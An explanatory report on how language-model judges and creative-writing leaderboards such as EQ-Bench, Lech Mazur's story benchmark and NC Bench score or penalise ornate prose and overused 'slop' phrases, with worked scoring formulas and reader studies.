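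Reputation seems to have influenced the survey too. Its respondents rated whole novels from the author and title. The blind readers ranked two thrillers above three literary novels, one of which had come seventh of 401 in the survey. Knowledge of the plot could also explain the difference in rankings, and the blind test was a small pilot with participants recruited from the researchers' social network. Still, anyone using human ratings as a standard for style would do better to collect them without names attached.

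### Enjoying kitsch

Asking readers which story they enjoy more avoids the word "literary", but their answers also reflect other tastes. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* that readers like machine-written stories because the stories are easy to take in. They adopt the philosopher Tomas Kulka's account of kitsch, in which kitsch appeals to stock emotions that nearly everyone shares, such as love or nostalgia. It presents its subject in a competent, conventional and instantly recognisable way, and adds little to what the audience already associates with it.

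The researchers chose ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash-fiction competition. They had GPT-4o extract the premise of each and write a new story from the premise alone. In a pilot with 60 readers, votes on which story was kitschier split almost evenly, mainly because people meant different things by "kitsch".

For the main study, 101 other readers first chose one of four definitions. They then compared stories without knowing who wrote them and reported which was kitschier and which they enjoyed more. The last two columns of the table give the estimated probability that a reader enjoyed the machine story more, depending on which story that reader found kitschier.

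| Reader's definition of kitsch | Readers | Found machine story kitschier | Enjoyed machine story more, if human story kitschier | Enjoyed machine story more, if machine story kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |
| Quirky or niche | 27 | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

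The first two definitions match the academic ones, and readers who chose them usually found the machine story kitschier. Readers preferred the machine story in 67% of all comparisons, with little difference between the groups.

Klinge and colleagues attribute the preference to hedonic fluency, the theory that people like things more when they are easier to process. They add that training models on human preferences strengthens the effect. They also cite research by Porter and Machery in which readers found ChatGPT's poems more straightforward than real poets' work and liked them better.

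The second row of the table fits this explanation best, but it covers only 17 readers and shows only an association. A well-made plot could make a story both easier to read and more enjoyable. To test whether fluency causes the enjoyment, researchers would have to make the same story harder or easier to read. The result also comes from ten pairs of stories and one model, so other models might do better or worse.

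Kitsch and purple prose overlap only in part. In one pair of stories about a grieving father who drinks, the human-written version says he "ferrets" a bottle out of his jacket when nobody is passing. In GPT-4o's version, his memory of the accident is "a raw, jagged knife twisting deeper with every breath". The knife metaphor is ornamental, but it is so familiar that readers can take it in with almost no effort.

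If Klinge and colleagues are right, people should enjoy familiar ornament like the knife and dislike ornament that interrupts their reading, like "eschaton". Oppenheimer's results also suggest this. GPT's high scores for Heilig's strangest sentences therefore can't simply reflect what people enjoy, but GPT could still be exaggerating what people call literary.

### Votes after a quick look

Public chatbot leaderboards collect many human votes, most of them cast after a short look at two answers. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, the programmer Sean Goedecke argues that these votes reward style over substance. His first reason is that people struggle to compare the content of two competent answers. When he asked about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India, he got two long replies that broadly agreed but emphasised different points, and he couldn't tell which was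 better. A voter in that position may choose the longer or friendlier answer.

His main example is Meta's Llama 4. The version Meta first entered on the voting site LMArena ranked second, and it seemed tuned to give very long answers full of emojis. When Meta replaced it with the standard version, the model dropped to 32nd. The two versions may have differed in other ways, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

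LMArena introduced a ranking that controls for length and formatting. Under it, Anthropic's models moved up, and OpenAI's and xAI's moved down. This shows that votes correlate with length and formatting, though a longer answer sometimes deserves to win.

Goedecke distinguishes voting on an answer from using it. Someone fixing a program soon finds out whether the advice works, while a voter can move on without trying it. Similarly, a reader of fiction can admire an opening paragraph without finishing the book. But Goedecke's evidence is about emojis, friendliness and length, and doesn't directly cover rare words or metaphor. Language models may exaggerate such tastes. The judges that Maia Polo and colleagues tested favored bold type more than people did.

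A quiz in *The New York Times* asked readers to choose quickly between passages by famous authors and versions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written after seeing the originals. Readers split 50/50 on the literary-fiction pair, which used an excerpt from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, according to the post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*. We can't tell from that percentage alone whether most readers had no strong preference or two groups had strong and opposite ones, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to use such votes as a standard.

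### A disputed prize

Experienced readers can disagree just as sharply. In May 2026, the judges of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize awarded the Caribbean regional prize to a story set in rural Trinidad. They praised its "lyrical precision" and the "restraint of its voice" (quoted in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code*, 2026). Within days, readers online were calling it machine-written, and Pangram, a program meant to detect AI text, flagged all of it. The author denied using AI, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*.

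The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, interviewed the regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It chose not to use AI detectors. On 22 June its director-general, Razmi Farook, announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the foundation was satisfied that AI had not been used to write the winning stories. The story later won the overall prize. In December, NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reported that the review had found the allegations unfounded, and that all the authors accused in that year's prize disputes were nonwhite, which has led people to ask whether the accusations were biased. The foundation's finding still conflicts with the detector's verdict.

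Skilled readers reached opposite verdicts on the story's prose, whoever or whatever wrote it. The regional judge admired "vivid, lush imagery" achieved "with remarkable economy". Kevin Jared Hosein, who won the regional prize in 2015, thought none of the metaphors and similes served the characters or the narrative. The Booker Prize winner Marlon James asked people to forget about AI for a moment and consider that a story had won with the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink."

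It is hard to say what describing a smile as a sunrise over a sink adds. A defender might say that the simile combines brightness and drudgery, because a day of housework starts at the sink. A reader would need to know more about the girl and the scene to judge that defence.

The critics' examples are also uneven. In *How to read postcolonial writing* (Geeska, 2026), Lina Abushouk complains of incomprehensible metaphors that got in the way of the plot, and her examples include a rum shop that "leaned into the road like a rotten tooth". Most readers could picture that shop at once. Many critics read the story after hearing that a machine had written it, and the experiment with Queneau's stories found that such a belief can change how people judge the same features.

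Time pressure could also have affected the judges' verdict. Kejera, whose own story made the prize's shortlist in 2020, points out in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026) that prizes and magazines ask their first readers, often volunteers, to get through hundreds of stories quickly. Kejera thinks this favours stories that reach their point within two paragraphs. If so, hurried readers reward a clear opening more than ornament. The foundation, however, describes a careful process in which at least seven people read each winner.

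### Taste or error?

Some of this disagreement involves no mistake, because how much ornament a passage needs depends partly on what its readers want. Someone who reads for the sentences will accept a slower plot for a surprising image that someone who reads for the plot may skip. The professional writers of Hemingway-bench disliked overwriting but also praised strong vocabulary.

Standards of plainness vary between cultures, too. A Global Voices article counts about 28 dashes in the disputed story's 3,385 words and asks who decides how many are too many. It links the question to how Caribbean people speak, following long, winding trails of thought before they reach the point. A judge trained to prefer short, direct sentences could mark down writing in this style because it is unfamiliar.

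Abushouk thinks cultural difference can be used to excuse bad writing. In her view, literary institutions in Europe and America expect postcolonial fiction to be opaque, so they accept incoherence that they would reject from a European writer. She compares this to the case of the Nigerian novelist Amos Tutuola, who asked Faber and Faber in the 1950s to correct his English. The publisher left the errors in because they made the book seem authentic. Kejera read every winning story since 2012 and found them too varied to call formulaic. This is evidence against the idea that this prize rewards one style, but not against Abushouk's reading of a particular story.

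Because tastes differ, ornateness bias has to be measured against a particular group of readers. In the equation from the first section, b/a is the credit for one unit of ornament relative to the credit for one unit of other merits. Readers have their own version of this ratio, so a judge's excess liking for ornament is

excess = (b/a for the judge) − (b/a for the readers).

Suppose the ratio is 0.5 for a judge, 0.3 for general readers and 0 for a panel of editors. The judge's excess is then 0.2 compared with general readers and 0.5 compared with the editors. A developer of an app for casual readers might reasonably use general readers as the standard, and a literary magazine might use the editors.

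Readers who are simply fooled by ornate prose would be a poor standard for any language-model judge. One way to identify them would be to swap the metaphors in an ornate story between sentences, so that the amount of ornament stays the same but the images no longer fit. Readers would then choose between the two versions. Those who like ornate prose for what it adds to a story should clearly prefer the original, while those who respond only to the amount of ornament would choose the scrambled version about half the time. Readers who reliably pick the original could serve as a standard even if they love ornament.

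## How do creative writing leaderboards penalise ornate prose and stock phrases?

EQ-Bench's Creative Writing leaderboard uses a language-model judge with instructions to mark down showy vocabulary and needless metaphor. Lech Mazur's story benchmark also uses language-model judges but has no specific penalty for ornate prose, although for a time its formula gave extra weight to a story's worst scores. NC Bench tests prose style without a judge, using fixed rules that count adverbs, clichés and overused words.

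Some figures on these leaderboards don't affect the ranking. EQ-Bench, for example, shows a slop score for each model but doesn't subtract it from the model's rating. On NC Bench, by contrast, every overused word lowers the score.

### EQ-Bench: instructions to the judge

Samuel Paech, first author of *Antislop*, runs EQ-Bench. He replaced the second version of its creative-writing test because the best models all scored too highly for the judge to tell them apart. *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* ("What is Creative Writing v3?"), a guide on the Japanese programming site Qiita, describes the third version and quotes Paech's explanations. For this version, he chose prompts that expose models' weaknesses rather than ones that help them write their best. The prompts call for humour, romance, a clear sense of where people and objects are, or an unusual narrator such as an animal.

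Each model answers 32 prompts three times, which gives 96 pieces. The ranking then takes four steps:

1. The judge scores each piece on its own against a rubric.
2. The rubric scores give the model a provisional rating.
3. The judge compares the model's pieces with those of models that have similar ratings. It picks a winner on each of nine criteria and marks the margin with one to five plus signs.
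4. A program turns the results into new ratings, giving wide margins more weight. It uses Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the ratings settle.

The rubric therefore sets a model's starting point and first opponents, while the comparisons determine its final place. Paech then rescales all the ratings so that DeepSeek R1 always has 1,500 and a small model, Ministral 3B, has 200. This keeps the ratings stable when new models are added and doesn't change the order.

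The nine criteria in the comparisons are:

- authentic characters and insight into them
- interest and originality
- quality of writing
- coherence of the plot, the characters' choices and the metaphors
- obedience to the prompt
- world and atmosphere
- avoidance of cliché
- avoidance of flowery wordiness and showy vocabulary
- avoidance of gratuitous metaphor and "poetic overload"

The last two criteria are EQ-Bench's penalty for ornate prose, and they do change the ranking. But ornate prose can also gain points on other criteria. Suppose a judge compares the overwritten story about Nora's kettle with the plain one, and every plus sign counts equally. If the overwritten story wins by two plus signs each on originality, quality of writing and atmosphere, and loses by two on each of the last two criteria, it still wins by six to four. To reverse the result, the judge would have to mark it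 down by an average of more than three plus signs on those two criteria.

Paech also cuts every piece to 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words, so that a model can't win by writing more. The cut doesn't limit how dense the ornament is. The plain scene with Nora is 142 characters long and the overwritten one is 298, so 4,000 characters can hold 28 plain scenes but only 13 overwritten ones. An ornate writer therefore fits in less than half as much story, which is a handicap if the judge rewards plot but not if it mainly rewards atmosphere.

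The guide also lists which biases Paech says he controls for and which he doesn't. The table combines that list with the three extra columns on the leaderboard.

| Possible bias or fault | What EQ-Bench does about it | Does this change the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for longer texts | Cuts each text to 4,000 characters | Yes |
| Preference for the text in a certain position | Controls for position | Yes |
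| Preference for complex vocabulary | Tells the judge to penalise it | Yes |
| Preference for confusing, over-poetic prose | Tells the judge to penalise it | Yes |
| Preference for slop | Shows a slop score | No |
| Repeated words and phrases | Shows a repetition score | No |
| Long words | Shows vocabulary complexity | No |
| Judge's preference for its own writing | Nothing | – |
| Preference for a cheerful or a dark tone | Nothing | – |
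| Harshness toward erotic content | Nothing | – |
| Judge's other tastes in style and content | Nothing | – |

The controls in the first four rows are not equally strong. Cutting a text to 4,000 characters works even if the judge favours long texts. The two penalties for ornament are meant to correct for the judge's taste, but they work only if the judge detects the fault. A judge that mistakes nonsense for poetry could classify every metaphor as purposeful and so find none gratuitous.

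Paech lists slop bias among the biases he doesn't control, so a judge that favours stock phrases can reward them without limit. The slop column warns readers but doesn't affect the rating. Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI* points out that a model can have both a high Elo score and a high slop score. Similarly, EQ-Bench states that the coloured columns for traits such as warmth and assertiveness on its emotional-intelligence leaderboard are purely informational and don't affect the Elo score.

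The rating also does not control for the judge's preference for its own writing, but EQ-Bench has measured this elsewhere. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes Judgemark, a test that evaluates the judges. Each judge scores stories by 19 models on 36 narrow criteria for good and bad writing. The results table has columns for the judge's bias toward its own stories and its bias toward models of the same family.

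CodeSOTA, a site that catalogues benchmarks, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge for Creative Writing v3, while the Qiita guide lists the newer Claude Sonnet 4. The difference matters because two judges can differ on what counts as a "gratuitous metaphor". Anyone who runs the benchmark themselves, for about $10 per model, chooses the judge in a setting. To get a rating comparable with the public ones, they must also load EQ-Bench's file of past results. If a different judge produced those results, the new rating combines scores from two judges.

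### Building a slop list

A slop score starts from a list of words and phrases. Paech and colleagues list those with the highest ratio of frequency in a model's output to frequency in human text. They have the model write 2,000 pieces from Reddit writing prompts, then count single words and, after removing function words such as "the" and "her", sequences of two and three words. The human frequencies for single words come from the wordfreq database. Those for sequences come from Reddit stories and from Project Gutenberg's mostly old, out-of-copyright books.

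A list that sorts words by how many times more often a model uses them than people do can rank a rare word above a common one. If people use a word once in 100 million words and a model uses it once in 100,000, the ratio is 1,000, yet a reader would see it about once per novel. Another word might have a ratio of only 5 and appear on every page. The second word would annoy readers much more, even though it ranks lower.

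To be fair, a leaderboard's list of overused patterns has to draw on many models. Paech and colleagues found that models in the same family overuse similar patterns and that different families overuse different ones. A list built only from Google's Gemma would miss some of the patterns Llama overuses, so a leaderboard that used only that list would penalise Llama too little.

### Scoring a passage for slop

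Here is a short invented passage of 40 words:

> Elara stopped at the edge of the lake. Her heart hammered against her ribs. Moonlight shimmered on the black water. "Is anyone there?" she called, her voice trembling slightly. Nobody answered, so she took off her boots and waded in.

It contains four of the patterns that Paech and colleagues found in Gemma 3 12B's fiction. Two are the words "Elara" and "shimmered". The others are three-word sequences, "heart hammered ribs", which Gemma used 1,192 times as often as people, and "voice trembling slightly", which it used 731 times as often. The first sequence matches because "against" and "her" drop out before the count. In its simplest form, the score is the number of listed items per 1,000 words:

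slop score = 1,000 × 4 / 40 = 100.

Changing only the heroine's name to Freya would lower the score to 75. If the passage opened a 1,000-word story that contained no other listed items, the whole story would score 4. Scores for short texts can vary this much, so it makes sense to calculate them over many pieces, such as the 96 that each model writes for EQ-Bench.

Most programs count more than individual words. The script in skills.sh's *slop-score* (2026) reports separate rates for listed words, three-word sequences and sentences of the form "not X but Y", and a combined score. Human writing scores about 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 20, GPT-4o in the upper 40s and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the upper 70s. These numbers aren't comparable with the 100 above, which is on a different scale.

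Tramel (2026), in *Slop Guard*, publishes a complete formula. His program checks blog posts and documentation, not fiction, but it shows how much the arithmetic matters. Each of about 80 listed words costs 2 points and each of about 50 listed phrases costs 3. The program adds up the points, divides by the length of the text in thousands of words to get a density, and calculates

score = 100 × e^(−0.04 × density),

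so here a high score is good. One of Tramel's sample texts has 49 words, including "seamless" and "delve" at 2 points each and an "It's not just a tool. It's…" construction at 3. The density is 7 / 0.049, or about 143, and the score rounds to 0. The same three faults in a text of 1,000 words would give a density of 7 and a score of 76.

Tramel also wanted to punish repetition of the same trick more than a scattering of different ones. An earlier version of his program had given full marks to a machine-assisted blog post, and a reader then complained about its repeated contrasts, such as "keywords, not questions". In the new version, the weight of some patterns increases each time they recur:

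weight = 1 + 2.5 × (number of occurrences so far − 1).

The third contrast of this kind therefore carries six times as much weight as the first, so a longer text can score lower even if the writer uses the contrast no more often. Suppose a writer uses one every 500 words, and the first has a weight of 1. A text of 1,000 words has two contrasts, with a total weight of 4.5, and scores 84. A text of 5,000 words has ten, with a total weight of 122.5, or 24.5 per 1,000 words, and scores 38. Tramel warns that his program marks down long texts even when the writing is fine, and the growing weights are probably one reason.

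Some models write longer stories than others, so any program that divides by length must avoid this effect to compare them fairly. The plain count per 1,000 words avoids it, but gives the same penalty to one stock phrase used four times as to four different ones.

### Counting long words

EQ-Bench measures vocabulary complexity as the share of words with three or more syllables, which is simpler than a slop score and needs no list. Heilig's plain text and his nonsense sentence are convenient for testing this measure because both have 14 words.

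In "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera", only "surveillance" and "camera" have at least three syllables, so the vocabulary complexity is 2/14, or 14%. The nonsense sentence has five such words, "Goetterdaemmerung's", "cryptographic", "eschaton", "existential" and "fluorescent", which gives 5/14, or 36%. For speakers who pronounce the middle syllable of "haemorrhaged", the figure is 6/14, or 43%. A program needs a pronouncing dictionary or a rule about vowels to handle such cases, and in a short text one word can change the result by seven points.

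The measure separates these two texts clearly. But the plain text's two long words, "surveillance" and "camera", are there because no shorter name for the object in the street would be as exact. The measure also does not detect metaphor. "The kettle, a lighthouse gone dark, was still putting down roots of warmth" has no word of more than two syllables, so its vocabulary complexity is zero, as it is for "The kettle was still warm."

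EQ-Bench displays this figure but does not use it in the ranking, so shorter words help a model's ranking only if the judge scores the writing better for them under the criterion on showy vocabulary.

### Mazur's benchmark: the weight of a bad score

In Lech Mazur's story benchmark for language models, every story must include ten assigned elements, among them a character, an object, a setting, a motivation and a tone. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the August 2025 version, in which each model wrote 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words. Seven language models graded every story from 0 to 10 on 16 questions, and a model's score was the average of the grades its stories received.

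The questions covered character, plot, atmosphere, craft, originality, cohesion and the use of the ten elements. None was about ornate prose, so a judge could penalise it only indirectly, for example under craft or cohesion, and might reward it under atmosphere. The narrow range of lengths limited the advantage of writing more. Using seven judges also reduced the effect of individual tastes, but not of tastes they all shared. If only one judge adds a point for metaphors, the average rises by a seventh of a point, but if all seven do, it rises by a full point.

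A later version of the rubric had 18 questions, and Mazur combined the answers with a power mean instead of a plain average. For n scores and an exponent p, the power mean is

M = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower exponents give more weight to the lowest scores. Mazur used 0.5, taking the square root of each score, averaging the roots and squaring the result.

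Suppose a purple story gets 9 for character, originality and atmosphere but only 3 for cohesion, because nobody can tell what happens in it. A plainer story gets 7 for all four. With equal weights, the square roots of the first story's scores are 3, 3, 3 and 1.73. Their average is 2.683, which squares to 7.20. The plainer story gets 7.00. The purple story's ordinary average is 7.50, so the power mean cuts its lead from 0.50 to 0.20, but it still wins despite a severe fault.

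The purple story's cohesion score would have to fall to about 2.5 before the two stories tied. A lower exponent would have penalised low scores more. As the exponent approaches zero, the power mean becomes the geometric mean (here, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together), which gives the purple story 6.84, so the plainer one wins.

The effect is even smaller with eighteen questions. If a story gets 9 on 17 of them and 3 on the other, with equal weights, its power mean is 8.58, less than a tenth of a point below its ordinary average of 8.67. That difference could still change the order of two models with almost equal scores, but one low score on clarity would rarely lower an ornate story's overall score much. For that, purple prose would have to lower the scores on several questions.

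### Mazur's change to pairwise ratings

In April 2026 Mazur archived the scores out of ten and began ranking models by pairwise comparison. The judges now read two stories written for the same ten elements and report which is better and by how much. Mazur corrects the margins for the judges' measured tendency to favour the story in a particular position. He then combines them into ratings with a method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In its basic form, the method assumes that the appeal of a model's stories varies along a bell curve around the model's rating, R. The chance that a story by model A beats one by model B is then

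P(A beats B) = Φ((R_A − R_B) / s),

where s reflects how much the stories vary and Φ converts its input into a probability. Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. If A's rating is higher by s, A wins 84% of the time.

Epoch AI notes that the new ratings are centred on zero and depend on which other models are in the pool, so a model's rating can change even when its stories haven't. Epoch therefore stopped updating its own copy of the results and kept the old scores.

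The change matters for ornate prose because it removed the one feature that gave a bad score extra weight. When a judge compares two whole stories, the weight given to an incomprehensible plot depends on the judge. The new safeguards make the contest fairer in other respects, since neither model gets easier elements in its assignment or benefits from the order of the stories. But they don't correct a judge's preference for ornate prose, because the ornament is in the story itself.

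### NC Bench: rules instead of a judge

Novelcrafter, which makes writing software for novelists, does not let the judge decide questions of style. Novelcrafter says its benchmark, *NC Bench*, tests how well models can assist writers with tasks such as drafting, summarising and translation. The benchmark's *Bad Writing Habits* test looks for faults such as purple prose, clichés, weak dialogue tags and words that models overuse.

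In a February 2026 run, NC Bench (2026) prompted DeepSeek V3 to write a scene in which two people with a difficult past meet again, then ran the scene through 30 detectors. Each detector gave a score from 0 to 100, and the overall score, 84.66, is the unweighted average. So a single detector can lower the overall score by at most 3.33 points. The table shows seven of the 30 detectors.

| Detector | Limit or list | What it found | Score | Cost to overall score |
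|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple prose | Under 4% adverbs, under 2% adverbs in "-ly", no stacked adjectives | 4.4%, 0.5%, none | 96.56 | 0.11 |
| Overused words | 290 words | 4 in 548 words | 63.50 | 1.22 |
| Overused adverbs | 58 adverbs | 2 in 548 words | 81.75 | 0.61 |
| Clichés | At most 1 per 800 words | None | 100 | 0 |
| "Not X but Y" | At most 1 per 1,000 words | None | 100 | 0 |
| Dashes and semicolons | At most 2% of sentences | 5% | 0 | 3.33 |
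| Sentences that open with words like "when" or "because" | At least 2% | None | 0 | 3.33 |

The scores for overused words and adverbs both fit a simple rule:

score = 100 × (1 − share of listed words / 2%).

The words "traced", "scanned", "trembled" and "efficient" were the four listed words in this 548-word story. That is 0.73%, which gives a score of 63.5. The score would reach zero at 2%, or about 11 listed words in this story. A human editor might not object to any of the four, since models overuse these words across thousands of stories and not necessarily in any single one.

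The purple-prose detector deducted a little because 17 of the 387 words it examined were adverbs. Only two of the 17 ended in "-ly", well within the limit, and it found no stacked adjectives. Most of the adverbs must have been shorter words, perhaps "then" and "still", which have little to do with ornate style. The detector did not penalise a demon's voice that "dripped like oil", because it doesn't check for similes.

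The equal weights also produce odd results. Replacing all four overused words would have raised DeepSeek's overall score by 1.22 points, while opening one sentence with "When" would have raised it by 3.33, because one sentence is more than 2% of the 45 that the detector examined. The ranking doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but it still reflects Novelcrafter's taste in its choice of rules, limits and weights.

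The scores also depend on how well a model follows instructions. The prompt for this story included a long style guide, with instructions to avoid clichés, adverbs and dashes, and to use vivid description only in bursts. A model that writes purple prose by default but follows instructions well could therefore get a high score. The prompt also set a minimum of 1,000 words. DeepSeek wrote about half that, which did not lower its score because no detector measures length.

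All 30 detectors affect a model's score, unlike EQ-Bench's extra columns. The detectors for overused words, adverbs and names seem to have the most influence through a category of their own. NC Bench's *AI-isms* ranks 118 models on that category, with ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite first at 93.4%. Avoiding listed words helps a model but doesn't put it at the top by itself. Seed 2.0 Lite scores 82.4% for creative writing as a whole, while GPT-5.4 in its reasoning mode, which is third on AI-isms, scores 91.2%.

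Price can also affect the order. NC Bench's composite ranking combines a model's score with its cost, speed and stability (how consistent its scores are). The page for one detector, *AI-ism word frequency*, seems to do something similar. GPT-5 has the highest score there, 74.3%, but is listed sixth, behind cheaper and faster models. A reader who wants to know which model uses the fewest stock words has to compare scores rather than ranks.

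The average score for that detector is only 31.8%, so most models use listed words often. Scores can also vary a lot between attempts. On one scenario, a small model, Rocinante 12B, scored 100, 75, 53, 36 and 14 in five tries. The rules always give the same text the same score, so the variation comes from differences between the stories. NC Bench averages over 18 scenarios, which makes a model's overall score much steadier than its score on a single story.

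Heilig's nonsense sentence would probably get full marks from the purple-prose detector, because it has no adverbs and no noun with more than one adjective. NC Bench also has a gibberish detector, which checks for word salad, repetitive loops and sentences of more than 800 words. If that detector missed the sentence too, only the sentence's vocabulary could lower its score, and "eschaton" would do so only if it were among the 290 listed words.

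## Do these penalties track quality or hide the bias?

The penalties catch some overwriting, but the evidence suggests they leave much of a judge's preference for ornate prose in place. In one published case, EQ-Bench's grader marked a story down for wordiness and excessive metaphor but still chose it because it rated the story better on everything else. Word lists count only familiar phrases, so they don't penalize a new metaphor that makes no sense. Removing stock phrases from a model's writing is useful in itself, but the main evidence that the writing stays good afterwards is the judgment of other language models.

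### Two tests of a penalty

A penalty that tracks quality should pass an agreement test and a bias test. In the agreement test, adding the penalty should make the judge agree with skilled readers more often on stories that weren't used to design it. In the bias test, the penalty should lower b, the credit the judge gives for ornament when quality stays the same.

Suppose a judge without the penalty agrees with a panel of professional writers on 110 of 200 pairs of stories, and adding the penalty reverses 30 of its verdicts. If 20 reversals correct mistakes and 10 introduce new ones, agreement rises to 120 pairs. With an even split of 15 and 15, agreement stays at 110, even though the winning stories may be plainer than before. The gain of 10 pairs in the first case could also be luck, because its standard error is about 5.5.

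The bias test is necessary because a leaderboard can make its winners plainer without changing the judge's bias toward ornament. If it disqualified the most ornate tenth of all stories, the average winner would contain less ornament, but the judge would still favour ornament among the remaining stories as much as before.

A word list can have a similar effect. Suppose the list covers only some kinds of ornament:

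score = a × quality + b × (listed ornament + other ornament) − d × listed ornament.

If b and d are both 0.5, listed ornament has no net effect on the score, but each unit of unlisted ornament still adds half a point. A model that replaces four units of listed ornament with four units of unlisted ornament gains two points, though its stories are no plainer or better.

A leaderboard could estimate how much ornament still helps from its own match results. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, describes a method for human votes that adds differences in length, headings and lists to the calculation of ratings. Applied to ornament, the formula would be

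P(A beats B) = σ(R_A − R_B + g × (ornament_A − ornament_B)),

where σ turns any number into a probability and g shows how much extra ornament helps a story once the models' ratings are taken into account. A positive g wouldn't prove bias, since the more ornate stories might be better. The leaderboard would need to calculate g for skilled readers on the same pairs and compare the two.

EQ-Bench lists the biases toward complex vocabulary and confusing poetry as controlled, but *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* gives no results from either kind of test. Telling a judge to penalise something is only a reason to expect a smaller bias.

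### A story that lost on restraint and won the match

The most detailed public example of these instructions in use is the story about starting college, which Surge AI used to criticise EQ-Bench. The prompt asked for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the American novelist Rita Mae Brown. Kimi K2 wrote the overwritten version and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the other. The table shows the grader's plus signs next to one professional writer's comments.

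| Criterion | Kimi K2 | Gemini 3 Flash | The professional writer on Kimi K2's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic characters and insight | 5 | – | Caught some of Brown's Southern, feminist voice |
| Interest and originality | 4 | – | – |
| Quality of writing | 4 | – | Nonsensical literary devices slow it down |
| Coherence | 3 | – | Not very coherent, with an ending like gibberish |
| Obedience to the prompt | 4 | – | Not really about starting college |
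| World and atmosphere | 4 | – | – |
| Avoidance of cliché | 4 | – | – |
| Avoidance of wordiness | – | 1 | – |
| Avoidance of poetic overload | – | 2 | Four metaphors in the first five sentences |
| **Total** | **28** | **3** | |

The grader detected the excess in Kimi K2's story, rating Gemini's higher on exactly the two criteria that EQ-Bench uses against purple prose, but it still chose Kimi K2's. Several human judges unanimously chose Gemini's.

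The penalty was only 3 plus signs out of a possible 10, even though the professional writer called the story "excessive to the point of parody". But with the maximum penalty of five plus signs on both criteria, Gemini's story would still have lost by 28 to 10, because of the credit that the grader gave its opponent on the other seven criteria.

Even a reader who loves metaphor would find some of that credit hard to defend. According to the professional writer, the story ends years after college, when the narrator has a law degree, two novels and an ex-wife. Checking that ending against the prompt doesn't require a view on style, yet the grader gave the story four plus signs for following instructions. The style may have raised the grader's other scores, or the grader may simply have failed to follow the plot.

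The grader also identified a fault and rewarded the text anyway when it judged the angry mother's text message, which involves no purple prose. It gave the stiff version four plus signs for being more interesting, "even if less realistic". A stronger penalty on metaphor would not fix this case.

### How plus signs become a rating

EQ-Bench's ratings give more weight to wide margins, but the Qiita guide gives no formula for combining the nine criteria. Kimi K2's story would win under any simple rule, since it won seven of the nine criteria and received 28 plus signs to the other story's 3.

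The effect of the two restraint criteria depends on how the rule converts plus signs into a match result. If each story's result is its share of the plus signs, Kimi K2 gets 28/31, or 0.90 of a win, instead of the full win it would have got without those criteria. In the Elo formula from the first section, with equal ratings and K set to 32, it gains 13 points instead of 16, a penalty of 3 points for an extremely overwritten story.

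Raising the weight of the restraint criteria would be a crude remedy. Each of the two would have to count more than nine times as much as each of the other criteria to reverse this result. Together they would then carry about 73% of the total weight, and a dull story with no ornament could beat almost any other story.

The same criteria could matter more in closer matches. They account for up to 10 of the 45 plus signs, and EQ-Bench mostly pairs models with similar ratings. If two stories were nearly level on the other seven criteria, a few plus signs for restraint would decide the winner. The college story match was so one-sided that we can learn little from it about how often this happens.

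It is also a single case, chosen by a critic. Surge's figure of 43% agreement suggests there are other such cases, but it doesn't show how many involve ornament. The two stories also differ in plot and voice, so the grader might have preferred Kimi K2's for its characters. Cutting half the metaphors from that story and running the comparison again would show how much of the 28 came from the metaphors.

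EQ-Bench could easily run a larger check by repeating the same matches with the two criteria left out of the prompt, then comparing both sets of verdicts with those of professional writers. Deleting the two scores afterwards wouldn't be enough, because a warning about poetic overload may also change how a judge scores the other seven criteria.

Some preference for literary-sounding prose may survive the penalties. The guide quotes Paech's warning that models tuned for role-play tend to score poorly because their prose is more casual and conversational. This is weak evidence, because those models may also write worse stories.

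### New metaphors pass a word list

An automatic count would probably not flag a simile in the college story that the professional writer singled out as nonsensical: "More like a hound circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past." None of its 14 words has three syllables, so its vocabulary complexity is zero. It has no stacked adjectives and no adverb in "-ly". Paech and colleagues listed each model's overused language, and the simile contains none of the 20 words or 20 three-word sequences that appear on the most lists.

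This weakness may explain a surprising result on NC Bench. In June 2026, GPT-5 ranked second of 118 models in NC Bench's table for overused language, with a score of 92.05%. Heilig's complaint about GPT-5's fiction was that its images were incoherent. A model can avoid overused words such as "shimmered" and "Elara" and still produce incoherent images, such as an eschaton pooling in a void.

One GPT-5 story from NC Bench (2026) shows what the program does and doesn't detect. Two old friends meet in a London bar, where the photographs on the wall are described as watching "with the kind of patience only paper learned". Later, tonic hisses in the pipes "like the past had decided to put a soundtrack to itself". The description of the photographs has the same fault as the "language older than absence" in Nora's house, because no fact about the photographs could make it true or false.

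The story scored 100 on the tests for purple prose, clichés and gibberish. The purple-prose detector found that 3.2% of the words it examined were adverbs, below its limit of 4%, and found no stacked adjectives. The story's overall score was 86.26. About 95% of the points it lost were for repeating the characters' names and for the way its sentences began, and almost none were for its similes.

Some of the ornament may be deliberate. When Eva tells her friend that she looks as if she was "born in a storm and decided to rent it", the friend asks whether sobriety has made her pretentious. A reader can tell that the line belongs to a character and is meant to sound pretentious. A program that counted metaphors would penalise it like any other metaphor.

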